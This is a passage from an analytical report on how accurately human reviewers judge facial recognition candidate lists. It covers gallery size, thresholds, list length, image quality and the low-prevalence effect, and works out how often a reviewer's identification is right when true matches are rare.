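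The software is now more than a decade old. Newer products are far better at finding the right person, but we can't infer from this how convincing their wrong candidates are. The passport office's gallery also holds 34.5 million images, far more than the million or more that White and colleagues searched, so the software has many more strangers to choose from. Reviewers taking the same test today might well find the target-absent lists harder.

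The experiments differ most from real work in how often the right person is on the list. In the experiments that included lists without the right person, Bruce and colleagues, Megreya, Fysh and colleagues and White and colleagues all put that person on half of the lists. White and colleagues did so because the officers had little time. At a rate of one match in 400 lists, most officers would have gone through all 180 lists without seeing a match, and the test would have measured almost nothing about their ability to find frauds.

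But nearly all the lists at a passport office are target-absent. If each of the 24 reviewers chose somebody from half of their 60 or so daily lists, together they would flag about 700 innocent applicants a day, and examiners would have to clear them all. That seems implausible, so reviewers probably choose somebody far less often at work than they did in the test, perhaps because they expect most lists to contain no match, or because a wrong choice creates work for a colleague.

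## Why are the candidates so hard to reject?

White and colleagues attributed the difficulty of their target-absent lists to the software, which could search more than a million passport photographs for lookalikes. Gallery size is an important reason candidates are hard to reject, but better algorithms and longer lists can also add to the difficulty. Poor probe images make the reviewer's job harder too, although researchers have reached opposite results on whether they make the software return more or fewer strangers.

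### Lookalikes in a large gallery

Two strangers chosen at random seldom look much alike, but a face search returns the closest lookalikes in the whole gallery. If the person in the probe photo is not in the gallery, the software avoids an error only by giving everyone in it a low score, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out.

As explained earlier, the FPIR depends on the number of people in the gallery (N) and the chance of a false match in a single comparison. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* calls that chance the false match rate (FMR):

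FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

An FMR of one in a million sounds very safe, but in a large gallery it is not.

| People in the gallery | Average number of strangers returned per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

With a million people in the gallery, a search returns one stranger on average. Some searches return two or three and others return none, so the FPIR is 63% rather than 100%.

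Most search algorithms make N separate comparisons, but NIST says that a "significant minority" do not, and the formula does not apply to them. Some adjust their highest scores so that the FPIR stays the same however large the gallery is. NIST gives the examples of SenseTime-006, whose FPIR grows with the gallery as the formula predicts, and NEC-005, whose FPIR does not. An agency therefore has to test its own product before relying on the formula. Adjusting the scores helps only agencies that use a threshold, because a detective who always receives 50 faces will presumably get much the same 50 either way.

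A larger gallery contains more people who resemble the person in the probe photo, so the wrong candidates tend to look more like that person. NIST averaged the similarity scores from 331,254 searches for people who were not on file, using galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. The scores tended to be higher with the larger gallery.

If a gallery holds 10 million strangers, a list of the 50 closest matches includes only one in every 200,000 of them. Even the last face on the detective's list resembles the probe more closely, by the software's measure, than about 199,999 out of 200,000 strangers would.

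Some of the closest lookalikes are relatives. Grother attributes the very high scores of some wrong candidates in a gallery of 12 million mugshots partly to twins and siblings. Identical twins make up only about 0.7% of the US population, so they could account for at most about one target-absent list in 140 if the people police search for are typical. Siblings are much more common. Grother also attributes the high scores to the database sometimes holding one person under two identities. The supposed stranger is then the person in the probe, and a reviewer who says "match" is right even though the records list two people.

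The number of lookalikes also depends on who is in the gallery and how well the software distinguishes people like them. In one NIST example, an algorithm's FPIR was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 women from Eastern Europe. If women are mostly mistaken for other women from the same region, those numbers explain only about a threefold difference. The remaining factor of about 60 would come from the algorithm's weaker ability to tell East Asian women apart. White and colleagues suggested that Caucasian applicants had more lookalikes because they were more numerous in the Australian gallery. That is reasonable, but group size alone is not enough to predict which group will have the most convincing wrong candidates.

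### Better algorithms and stricter thresholds

An old algorithm may give photos of two strangers a high score because the lighting or head angle is the same. A reviewer can easily see that the faces differ. Lighting and pose affect a better algorithm less, so the strangers it ranks highest are more likely to have similar faces.

Newer algorithms may make human review harder by returning wrong candidates who look more plausible. Clothier, Michalski and colleagues raised this problem in a 2024 paper, *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?*, which Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026) cite as evidence of it in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*.

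A stricter threshold could have a similar effect by removing the wrong candidates who are easiest to reject. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with 801 volunteers untrained in comparing faces. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of about 2,100 people to find high-scoring pairs of different people, then sorted these pairs into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair would pass. Pairs in the loosest band would pass a threshold with an FMR of 1 in 1,000 but fail one set at 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the strictest band would pass at 1 in 100,000 but fail at 1 in a million.

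Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, all selected using the same algorithm. Nine showed different people, three from each band, and the other three showed the same person twice. The researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, after removing twins. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. The midpoint was "I am not sure", which the researchers counted as "different".

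Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. The paper's d' and c values can be converted back into error rates for each algorithm (A to D).

| Algorithm | Loosest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

Most of the increase came between the middle and strictest bands. Sensitivity (d') was 1.81 in the loosest band, 1.70 in the middle one and 1.24 in the strictest. The strictest band was harder than the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose designers used software, expert review and ratings from ordinary people to choose difficult pairs. People score between 1.64 and 1.75 on that test.

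The criterion (c) also fell, from 0.46 in the loosest band to 0.18 in the strictest. Edakoth and colleagues interpret this as reviewers becoming less inclined to say "different", but the simpler explanation is that the people in the strictest band looked more alike. The volunteers saw all the pairs in random order and did not know which band a pair came from. The researchers also used the same hit rate, 67%, to calculate c for every band, so c had to fall as false alarms rose.

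A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer errors overall. Suppose the software compares 10 million pairs of different people. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, it wrongly matches 10,000 pairs, and reviewers with the error rates in this study would accept about 880 of them. At 1 in 100,000, it wrongly matches 100, and the reviewers would accept about 21. The reviewers catch a smaller share of the software's errors at the stricter threshold, about 79% rather than 91%, but the number of errors that survive review still falls by a factor of about 40.

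The differences between algorithms are less certain than the overall trend. About 200 people judged the pairs for each algorithm, which is enough to measure how hard those pairs were. But each algorithm supplied only three pairs per band, so one unusually similar pair could have raised algorithm C's error rate considerably. This evidence is too limited for an agency to choose between products, but it is a good reason to test the agency's own reviewers on the wrong candidates each product returns.

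The setting was also easier than a police search. The photographs were uniformly good, and volunteers judged one pair at a time. They did not know the software's result, so it could not influence them. Three quarters of their pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

The gallery was also tiny. In a search of 10 million people with equally good photographs, the first ten or so strangers on the list would typically pass a threshold of 1 in a million. They would score above the experiment's strictest band, and the next 40 would fall within it. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse on faces above that band, and the trend across the three bands supports this. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers.

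### More candidates, more chances to be wrong

The same formula works for a reviewer. If f is the chance of wrongly accepting each candidate, and the judgements are independent, the chance of a false identification from a target-absent list of n candidates is

1 − (1 − f)^n

An error rate of 1% per candidate gives an 8% chance of a false identification from a list of 8 candidates, 39% from a list of 50 and 63% from a list of 100.

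The formula overestimates the risk in the experiments where it can be checked. At the 21% error rate that Edakoth and colleagues found in their strictest band, it predicts that people would choose somebody from 85% of target-absent lists of eight. White and colleagues' untrained participants chose somebody from about half of their lists, which corresponds to an error rate of about 8% per face. The comparison is loose because the photographs and algorithms differed, but Megreya and Burton's students also chose somebody far less often than the formula predicts from their error rate on single pairs.

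A reviewer knows that at most one candidate can be right, so if three look plausible, each is a reason to doubt the other two. Someone who saw the same three faces in separate tests could accept them all. Candidates also look less like the searched face further down the list, so the 90th is usually easier to reject than the first.

The rate of false identifications also depends on how much reviewers differ. Suppose half of an agency's reviewers never make a mistake and the other half wrongly accept 2% of candidates. The average error rate is 1%, but the agency would make false identifications from 43% of target-absent lists of 100 candidates, rather than the 63% that the formula gives. The figure is lower because the careless reviewers often make several mistakes on the same list, and each list is counted only once.

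Long lists could also make reviewers worse at judging each face, for example because they get tired or lose track of which faces they have ruled out. The formula would then underestimate the effect of adding candidates.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested lists of different lengths on inexperienced reviewers in one experiment and experienced reviewers in another. Both groups had more false alarms and fewer hits with lists of 100 than with shorter lists. Reviewers also took longer over the lists of 100 and were less confident in their decisions.

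The reviewers became worse at separating the right face from the wrong ones. Greater willingness to choose cannot explain this result, because it would have raised hits as well as false alarms. A list of 100 can include up to 99 wrong faces along with the right one, and a reviewer may pick a lookalike before reaching the right face or after forgetting it. Experienced reviewers showed the effect too.

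Heyer and colleagues concluded from response times that reviewers reached their accurate answers quickly, but guessed and made many errors if the search failed. This could be especially harmful when the right person is not on the list, because the reviewer can't recognise the face and stop early. Instead, the reviewer looks through every face and is left with a handful of lookalikes and no clear answer. "Nobody" would be the correct answer, but it may feel like giving up after studying 100 faces.

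Shorter lists are an obvious remedy, but they leave out the right person more often. Heyer and colleagues found that the effect of list length varied with operational context, so their results do not establish a single best length.

### Blurred, dark and low-resolution probes

Face recognition is almost perfect in tests that use good photographs for both the probe and the gallery. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that police probes often come from surveillance video, in which the face may cover very few pixels. Cuellar and colleagues found that worse probes produced fewer false positives, contrary to what one would expect.

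The researchers used artificial faces so that they could change one property of an image at a time and still know exactly who was in it. From a pool of 50,000 generated faces, they drew a gallery of 167 faces and a set of 167 probes, 84 of which showed people who were not in the gallery. They varied the probes' contrast, brightness, motion blur, resolution and head angle, and repeated the procedure 256 times with new samples. For each probe, the open-source algorithm ArcFace returned every gallery face that met the threshold its developers recommended.

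The FPIR was highest when the probe was close to its original quality and generally fell as the image got worse, particularly with heavy blur or low brightness. The software also missed more of the people who were in the gallery, especially at low resolution. Degrading a face apparently lowered its similarity scores against everyone, so fewer faces of any kind passed the threshold.

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, seem to contradict this. They used mugshots of about 26,000 people, with each person's most recent photograph as the probe and the older ones in the gallery, and blurred the probes or reduced their resolution. At a certain point, the search "breaks", in their words, and false positives rise dramatically.

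Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups counted different things. Cuellar and colleagues measured the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which depends on a threshold. Bhatta and colleagues counted a false positive whenever a stranger scored higher than the right person, regardless of any threshold.

Made-up scores show how both results can be true. With a sharp probe, the right person might score 0.9 and the most similar stranger 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, the software returns both, and it would return the stranger even if the right person were not on file. With a blurred probe, the right person might score 0.30 and the stranger 0.35. Neither score passes the threshold, so the FPIR falls. But if the software ranks the faces without a threshold, the stranger moves from second place to first.

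Police investigators normally search without a threshold, so Bhatta and colleagues' result is more relevant to them. A drop in everybody's scores does not remove any wrong faces from their lists. A poor probe image may, however, push the right person off the list. If investigators ask for more candidates to compensate, the reviewer has to reject more lookalikes using the same poor image.

An agency that does use a threshold should not count on low-quality probes to reduce its false positives either. Grother warns that very low resolution can produce high scores between strangers, and gives an example in which one of the two images is only 32 by 24 pixels. He also shows that the false match rate at a fixed threshold rises as people turn their heads away from the camera, but head angle had a comparatively small effect in Cuellar and colleagues' experiment. Cuellar and colleagues also cite later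 research in which degrading both the probe and gallery photographs substantially raised false positives. Perhaps the software scores two faces as more similar when they are blurred in the same way.

Cuellar and colleagues' setup may also have exaggerated the fall. Their threshold was permissive, so many strangers passed it when the images were good, and that number had plenty of room to fall. The setting they used to generate faces tends to reduce variety, so the artificial people may have looked more alike than real ones. They had the software process every image, even those where it found no face, and they tested only one algorithm on a gallery of 167. They conclude that the relationship between image quality and FPIR depends on the operating conditions.

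None of these image-quality experiments included human reviewers. Edakoth and colleagues point out that people can use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. A mole on the wrong cheek can rule out the software's top-ranked candidate, but only if the probe is sharp enough to show it. Blur may preserve a general resemblance but hide the small differences that a reviewer needs to reject a lookalike. The reviewer would then be relying on the same broad similarities as the software, and the review would add little protection.

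Reviewers also have to allow for differences between photographs of the same person. Clothier (2019), in *The Impact of Age on Human Face Matching Performance*, explains that when the right person is absent, people can widen the range of changes they consider possible until it includes the differences between two strangers. They can attribute a different jawline to a bad camera angle, and can explain away much larger differences as several years of ageing.

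Clothier tested 42 people on lists of eight children, with photographs taken five years apart. They were right on 30% of lists for children aged 10 to 15, 26% for those aged 5 to 10 and 16% for those under 5. Accuracy did not differ significantly between lists with and without the target, so participants probably chose a wrong child from well over half of the lists without the target.

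## Do reviewers become more careful when true matches are rare?

Most of the list experiments described so far put the right person on half of the lists. Real reviewers usually see true matches less often. If they know this, they may demand a closer resemblance before saying "match", which would produce fewer false identifications per target-absent list but more missed matches.

In experiments with pairs of faces, people became more careful when they knew that matches were rare, either because the researchers told them or because they learned it from feedback. The change was modest, and in one experiment people who had not been told the proportions became less careful.

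### Rare targets in other searches

Some of the first research on the low-prevalence effect concerned airport baggage, where weapons are extremely rare. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) describe a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and a much larger share when only 1% did.

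People also made fewer false alarms when tools were rare, as Boudry, Nador and Ramon note in *Determinants of Face Recognition* (2024). Being worse at spotting tools would not by itself explain this drop. More misses together with fewer false alarms suggest that people had become more reluctant to say a tool was there, which is a rise in the criterion (c).

Another possible reason for the misses is that people who seldom find anything stop looking before they have checked the whole image. There is less to search when two faces are side by side, but a reviewer can still decide after a glance at the general resemblance, without comparing the ears or the jaw.

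### When the rare item is a mismatch

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, looked for the same effect in identity checks. Participants saw a face next to an identity card and decided whether both photographs showed the same person. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, they missed 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. Davis and colleagues give the figures as 20% and 45%, so the error rate roughly doubled in both accounts.

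Papesh and Goldinger also tested whether these errors were just hasty answers. They gave participants a chance to reconsider, which can correct rash decisions in searches for objects. They also told participants to deliberate carefully and warned them after mistakes, but the errors persisted. Participants apparently still thought that the two faces belonged to one person, because they would have corrected a wrong key press on a second look.

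Participants wrongly accepted mismatched pairs faster than they correctly rejected them. Davis and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced scrutiny, but some pairs may also have looked so alike that participants quickly accepted them.

People in this study accepted more wrong faces when mismatches were rare. In most face searches, matches are rare instead, so the low-prevalence effect predicts that reviewers will miss more true matches. The study is therefore not evidence that reviewers make more false identifications when the right person is rarely on the list.

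| | Mismatches are rare | Matches are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Checking travellers' passports | Searching passport applications for second identities |
| Usual correct answer | "Same person" | "Different people" |
| Expected change in criterion (c) | Lower | Higher |
| Error that should become more common | Accepting the wrong person | Missing the right person |

Papesh and Goldinger's result is more relevant to London's live cameras, where 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct. An officer who has seen hundreds of correct alerts may be too ready to accept one of the ten wrong ones. The same could happen wherever one member of staff checks another's work, because the checker gets used to saying "match" if nearly every candidate a colleague passes on is the right person.

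### Studies that found no loss of accuracy

Studies disagree about whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. In experiments by Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell in 2010, participants judged 50 pairs of faces, the last of which was always a mismatch. For one group, 24 of the first 49 pairs were also mismatches. For the other group, none were, so mismatches made up only 2% of the pairs. The second group was no worse at detecting the final mismatch, and in several versions of the experiment it did better.

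*You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) objects to the choice of the last pair. Its two faces had an average similarity rating of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the earlier mismatches. People who had already seen 24 obvious mismatches may have overlooked a subtle one because it looked like a match by comparison.

That could explain why the group with many mismatches did badly, but not why people did well after seeing 49 matches in a row. Weatherford and colleagues attribute the second result to the photographs. The two pictures of each person were taken about 15 minutes apart, so true matches looked nearly identical and even a subtle mismatch could stand out. A subtle mismatch would not stand out at a real passport desk, where the photograph may be ten years old.

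Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, also found no significant loss. Their 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, with advice from face recognition software on each pair. Mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of a block, and participants did not know these proportions.

This is weak evidence that rarity does no harm, because the 10% block had only four mismatched pairs and the 5% block had two. In the 10% block, the estimated odds of judging a mismatched pair correctly, relative to a matched pair, were about a quarter of those in the balanced block. The margin of error ran from 0.07 to 1.02, where 1 means no difference, so the data are compatible with either a large effect or none.

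Kokje and colleagues found that participants leaned considerably toward answering "match" in both blocks with few mismatches. This need not reduce overall accuracy, because the lean can prevent more errors on the common matches than it adds on the rare mismatches.

### When the rare item is a match

Weatherford and colleagues (2020) also tested rare matches, the situation that search reviewers face. In their first experiment, 91 students judged 140 pairs of faces, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were matches. The students made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer. When matches were rare, they missed more of them and wrongly accepted fewer mismatches.

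Two further experiments reduced the share of matches to 10% and varied whether students received feedback on whether their answers were right. With photographs taken at least six months apart, prevalence changed students' criterion for declaring a match only if they received feedback. Students without feedback apparently did not notice that one kind of pair was rare, or did not act on it. With selfies at least a year older than the comparison photograph, the criterion varied with prevalence even without feedback, but accuracy did not vary with prevalence.

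Professionals behaved much like everyone else. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports three experiments with more than 2,200 people, including bouncers, bartenders, police officers and security guards. Each person judged 100 pairs, and some people saw only 10 matches. In all three experiments, the criterion was highest when matches were rare, and the shift again depended on feedback.

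In the third experiment, the security staff who checked IDs in their current job had done so for about eight years on average. Nearly everyone they meet at work presumably carries a genuine card, so they should be used to saying "match". Even so, they showed the same pattern as people without such experience. This suggests that a reviewer's criterion depends more on the cases they have seen recently than on long habit, and that staff who move from a passport desk to face searches could adjust quickly if they learned how often they were right.

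None of these professionals was a face search reviewer. Rare matches increased caution more consistently than they reduced people's ability to tell faces apart. In the first two experiments with professionals, sensitivity (d') was lower with rare matches than with equal numbers of matches and mismatches, but in the third and largest it was not.

### What happened when people were told

Davis and colleagues ran the clearest test of how people judge faces when they know in advance that matches are rare. In their second experiment, 841 volunteers each judged 50 pairs of photographs. The two photographs in a pair were taken anywhere from the same day to ten years apart. The volunteers had scored well on two standard face tests, but not well enough to count as super-recognisers, the roughly 2% of people who are best at recognising faces.

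Matches made up 90%, 50% or 10% of the pairs. The researchers told participants whether matches or mismatches were more common, but not the exact proportions. With 10% matches, for example, participants read in the instructions that "the majority of trials in this research are mismatched trials".

| Share of pairs that matched | Hit rate | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
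| 90% | 81% | 85% | 2.53 | Not reported in the text |
| 50% | 80% | 86% | 2.21 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 70% | 89% | 2.23 | 0.35 |

People who expected few matches missed 30% of true matches, compared with 20% in the balanced condition. They wrongly accepted 11% of mismatched pairs, compared with 14%, a reduction of about a fifth. They had become more cautious, but their ability to tell faces apart (sensitivity) was almost the same.

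The estimated fall in the hit rate is less precise than one would expect from the number of participants. When 10% of pairs were matches, each person saw only five matching pairs, so the drop from 80% to 70% amounts to half a pair per person. Those five pairs also may not be typical of faces in general.

The researchers also added the balanced condition later, at the request of the journal's reviewers, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other two. However, the later volunteers had similar ages and test scores to the earlier ones. The two original groups, which were randomly assigned, differed by almost the same amount, with hit rates of 81% and 70%.

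### What happened when people were not told

The first experiment by Davis and colleagues, with 317 super-recognisers and 452 people of typical ability, produced the opposite result. It used the same pairs of faces, but the researchers did not tell participants that one kind of pair was rare.

When matches were rare, the people of typical ability rejected fewer of the mismatched pairs than in the balanced condition, by roughly six percentage points, or about a third of a standard deviation. They made more false identifications for the same number of mismatched pairs instead of becoming more careful.

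Prevalence made no reliable difference to super-recognisers' correct rejections. They may be less susceptible to it, or the test may have been too easy to show an effect. They correctly rejected 94% of mismatched pairs on average, and about one in ten got all 50 pairs right.

People of typical ability may have become less careful because they expected half of the pairs to match, as in a face test all the participants had taken earlier. After answering "different" ten times in a row, they might have become uneasy and started looking for a pair to call "same". Davis and colleagues doubt this explanation because the effect would have had to disappear entirely in the other experiment, where they told people that most pairs were mismatches. But telling people this should correct a mistaken belief that half of the pairs match.

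A similar reversal occurs with much simpler judgements. When blue dots become rare in a series of blue and purple ones, people can start to call more of the purplish dots blue. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes an experiment by Lyu in which people became more reluctant to report the rare colour if they received feedback and more willing if they didn't. Davis and colleagues gave no feedback during the test, so their uninformed participants may similarly have widened their idea of what counts as the same person.

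The choice of photographs could also explain the result. Only five matching and five mismatched pairs appeared in all three conditions, and 20 of the 45 mismatched pairs in the 10% match condition appeared in no other condition.

Davis and colleagues tried to make the sets equally difficult, using results from 248 applicants for jobs that required excellent face matching. The applicants were right on 88% of both the matching and the mismatched pairs in every set. But the extra mismatched pairs may still have been harder than the others for people of typical ability, who would then have made more false identifications without changing their criterion. This would also explain why prevalence made no reliable difference to super-recognisers, whose ability was closer to that of the applicants.

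The photographs cannot explain the result for people who were told that matches were rare. They saw the same pairs but rejected more of the mismatches. If the set with few matches contained harder mismatches, the true increase in caution was larger than the experiment showed.

Davis and colleagues conclude that people overlook rare items only if they know in advance that they are rare. But the informed participants were also better with faces than the uninformed people of typical ability, so the comparison mixes the effect of knowing with the effect of ability. Giving the instructions to a random half of a single group would have separated the two. The data are public, so other researchers could at least check whether the reversal holds for the ten pairs that everyone saw.

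Real reviewers probably fall between the informed and uninformed groups. A passport officer who checks 60 lists a day must know that frauds are rare. A detective who runs a few searches a year may not know how often the culprit is in the gallery, and might assume that a computer would return 50 faces only if one of them was right.

The feedback that reviewers do get could also make them more cautious. An examiner may send back the case of an innocent applicant, but a missed fraud seldom comes to light. Weatherford and colleagues (2020) point out that the reverse is true at identity checks, where staff are more likely to learn that they rejected a true match than that they accepted a false one. Someone whose genuine card is rejected can produce other proof of identity, while an impostor who gets through is unlikely to admit it.

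### Fingerprints

Fingerprint comparison helps test whether the effect is limited to faces, because examiners also judge whether two samples come from the same person. In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, Growns and Kukucka had 287 people judge 100 pairs of prints and varied the share that matched, including a condition with 10%. The share of matching pairs affected both misses and false alarms, as in the experiments with faces.

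In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, Dunn, Helm and colleagues (2022) extended this work to people training for forensic jobs. They describe the more dangerous side of the effect, where people who see mostly matching prints more often call non-matching prints a match. In Prolific's interview *What does the low prevalence effect mean for forensic science*, one of the researchers says that participants in the control condition had the usual error rates for novices, but that making matches common led to significantly more false alarms.

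These findings make it less likely that the face results are peculiar to a few sets of photographs. They also suggest that the risk of false identifications from the low-prevalence effect is greatest when nearly everything matches, which is not the case in most face searches. But fully trained fingerprint examiners are much more accurate than novices, and these experiments do not show how strongly the effect applies to them.

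### How cautious should a reviewer become?

Signal detection theory assumes that a reviewer's impression of how alike two faces are can be placed on a scale. The reviewer says "match" when the impression is above a point called the criterion (c), and the theory lets us calculate which criterion would produce the fewest errors. In the standard model, impressions of same-person pairs form a bell curve centred on d'/2, and impressions of different-person pairs form one centred on −d'/2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

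An impression at point x is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a same-person pair as from a different-person pair. If p is match prevalence, different-person pairs are (1 − p)/p times as common as same-person pairs. The reviewer should say "match" only when the evidence outweighs that difference:

e^(d'x) > (1 − p)/p

The ideal criterion is the point at which the two sides are equal:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d'

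When half of the pairs match, the ideal criterion is 0. In the experiment by Davis and colleagues, 10% of the pairs matched and d' was 2.23, so the ideal criterion was ln(9) ÷ 2.23, or about 0.99. The informed participants' criterion was only 0.35. A reviewer with the same sensitivity and the ideal criterion would find about 55% of the matches and wrongly accept about 2% of the mismatches. The informed participants found 70% of the matches and wrongly accepted 11% of the mismatches.

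Overall, the participants gave the wrong answer on about 13% of pairs. If they had said "different" every time, they would have been wrong on 10%.

Averaging could explain part of the gap, since people differed greatly and an average d' does not correspond exactly to average error rates. But calculating d' from the group's average rates gives 1.75, which would raise the ideal criterion to about 1.26 and widen the gap.

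The participants may still have responded well to what they knew, because the researchers had told them only that the "majority" of pairs were mismatches. A criterion of 0.35 would have been ideal for someone who took this to mean 69%. Participants could have worked out from the test that the true share was higher, but without feedback they could not be sure which of their answers were right.

The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If they are not, the formula becomes

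c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false identification ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d'

With 10% matches, a criterion of 0.35 would be ideal for someone who considered a miss about four times as bad as a false identification. Volunteers may well have felt that way, since finding a match can seem like the purpose of the task.

Police might reasonably take the opposite view. If a false identification is ten times as bad as a miss, the ideal criterion at 10% prevalence rises to about 2.0, and the reviewer finds only 18% of the true matches. Many investigators would consider such a search useless. This caution would be easier to accept if the police had other ways of finding the culprit.

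How careful a reviewer should be depends on the harm each error does as well as on how rare true matches are. Suppose a passport officer judges one candidate per application and 1 in 400 is a true match. If a miss and a false identification were equally bad, an officer with a d' of 2.23 would have an ideal criterion of about 2.7 and would catch only 6% of the frauds, making the search almost pointless. But a false identification here mainly means extra work for an examiner, while a miss gives a fraudster a passport. If the office considers a miss 399 times as bad, the ideal criterion returns to 0.

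### From pairs to lists

The experiments that made matches rare used pairs of faces, but a search reviewer is given a list. Boudry and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier study that had systematically varied how often the target was present in face recognition tasks. They adapted a memory test in which people learn the faces of six men and then look for them in sets of three photographs. The participants were 60 relatives of one of the researchers.

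In some phases of the test, every set included one of the six target men, and in others only half did. Participants found 71% of the targets when every set included one, but 57% when half did. Boudry and colleagues conclude that including sets without a target makes people miss more targets, as in other kinds of visual search.

However, participants could not answer "nobody" in the phases where a target was always present. Someone who recognised none of the three faces had to guess, and a third of such guesses would be right. If participants had answered "nobody" every time they missed the target in the mixed phases, forcing them to guess would have raised their hit rate from 57% to 71%, which matches the observed increase. But they probably chose the wrong face in some of those cases, so guessing may explain only part of the increase.

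The study also has little bearing on false identifications. Boudry and colleagues analysed only the sets that included a target, because some phases had no target-absent sets to compare. Targets were also never rare, appearing in at least half of the sets.

When reviewers search lists, it is unclear whether their caution depends on how many lists contain a match or how many faces are matches. If 43% of lists contain the right person and each list has 50 faces, only about one face in 116 is a true match. A reviewer who responded to the rarity of matches among individual faces would be extremely cautious. In Megreya and Burton's experiment with stills, only one face in 20 was a match, yet students chose somebody from most of the arrays, so they probably judged each array as a whole rather than as ten separate faces.

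At the rate in White and colleagues' test, the passport office's 24 reviewers would flag about 700 innocent applicants a day. Informed participants in Davis and colleagues' study made a fifth fewer false alarms, but the same reduction here would still leave more than 550 flags a day, which is implausibly many. If reviewers are much more selective than that at work, one reason may be that true matches are far rarer there than 10%.

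An experiment could measure this directly by showing reviewers the same target-absent lists while varying how many other lists contain the right person. White and colleagues avoided realistic prevalence because it would have left too few true matches to test, but false identifications could still be measured. With four true matches among 180 lists, each officer would still review 176 lists where any choice would be wrong.

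## How far can an identification be trusted when true matches are rare?

When a reviewer picks someone from a candidate list, the chance that the pick is right depends on both the reviewer's skill and how often the lists contain a true match. If true matches are rare enough, most identifications are false even when the reviewer makes few mistakes.

### The chance that a chosen candidate is right

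The calculation needs four quantities:

- p is match prevalence.
- h is the chance that the reviewer chooses the right person from a target-present list.
- m is the chance that the reviewer chooses somebody else from a target-present list.
- a is the chance that the reviewer chooses anybody from a target-absent list.

Correct identifications come from a share p × h of all lists. False identifications come from target-present lists (p × m) and from target-absent lists ((1 − p) × a). The chance that a chosen candidate is right is the correct identifications divided by all identifications:

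p × h ÷ [p × (h + m) + (1 − p) × a]

Suppose a reviewer picks the right person from half of the lists that contain them (h = 0.5), picks somebody else from 20% of those lists (m = 0.2), and picks somebody from half of the lists that don't contain the right person (a = 0.5). These rates are assumed, although the last is close to what White and colleagues found for ordinary passport officers. If 100 of 1,000 lists contain the right person, the reviewer makes 50 correct and 20 false identifications from those lists, and 450 false identifications from the other 900. Only 50 of the 520 identifications, or about 10%, are correct.

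| Match prevalence | Chance of being right if a = 0.5 | Chance of being right if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.25% | 1.2% |

In the bottom row, the chosen face has a 0.25% chance of being the right person, the same as the match prevalence, because this reviewer is as likely to choose somebody from a target-absent list as to choose the right person from a target-present one. The review still narrows the search, since each face on a list of eight had an average chance of 1 in 3,200 beforehand and the chosen face has a chance of 1 in 400.

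The last column shows the effect of training or a new procedure that cuts a to 0.1. At 10% prevalence, the chance that an identification is right triples to 31%. At a prevalence of 1 in 400, it rises almost fivefold, but only to 1.2%. In 800 lists at that lower prevalence, the improved reviewer would make one correct identification and about 80 false ones. For half of the identifications to be right, the reviewer would have to choose somebody from fewer than one in 1,300 target-absent lists.

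Wrong choices from target-present lists matter much less when matches are rare. When a, the rate of false identifications from target-absent lists, is 0.1 and half of all lists contain the target, eliminating these wrong choices would raise the chance that an identification is correct from 63% to 83%. If only 1 in 400 lists contains the target, that chance would stay at 1.2%.

An identification can be trusted even when true matches are rare, as long as false alarms are much rarer. Few of the faces scanned by London's live cameras were true matches, but nearly all the alerts were correct because the software wrongly flagged only about three faces in a million.

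### Why more careful reviewers can make more false identifications

When true matches are rare, both the number and the share of false identifications can rise, even though people who expect few matches become more careful. To show why, the table converts the error rates of the informed volunteers tested by Davis and colleagues into counts for 1,000 pairs of faces.

| Per 1,000 pairs | 50% matches | 10% matches |
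|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 500 | 100 |
| True identifications | 400 (80%) | 70 (70%) |
| Mismatched pairs | 500 | 900 |
| False identifications | 70 (14%) | 99 (11%) |
| Share of identifications that are correct | 85% | 41% |

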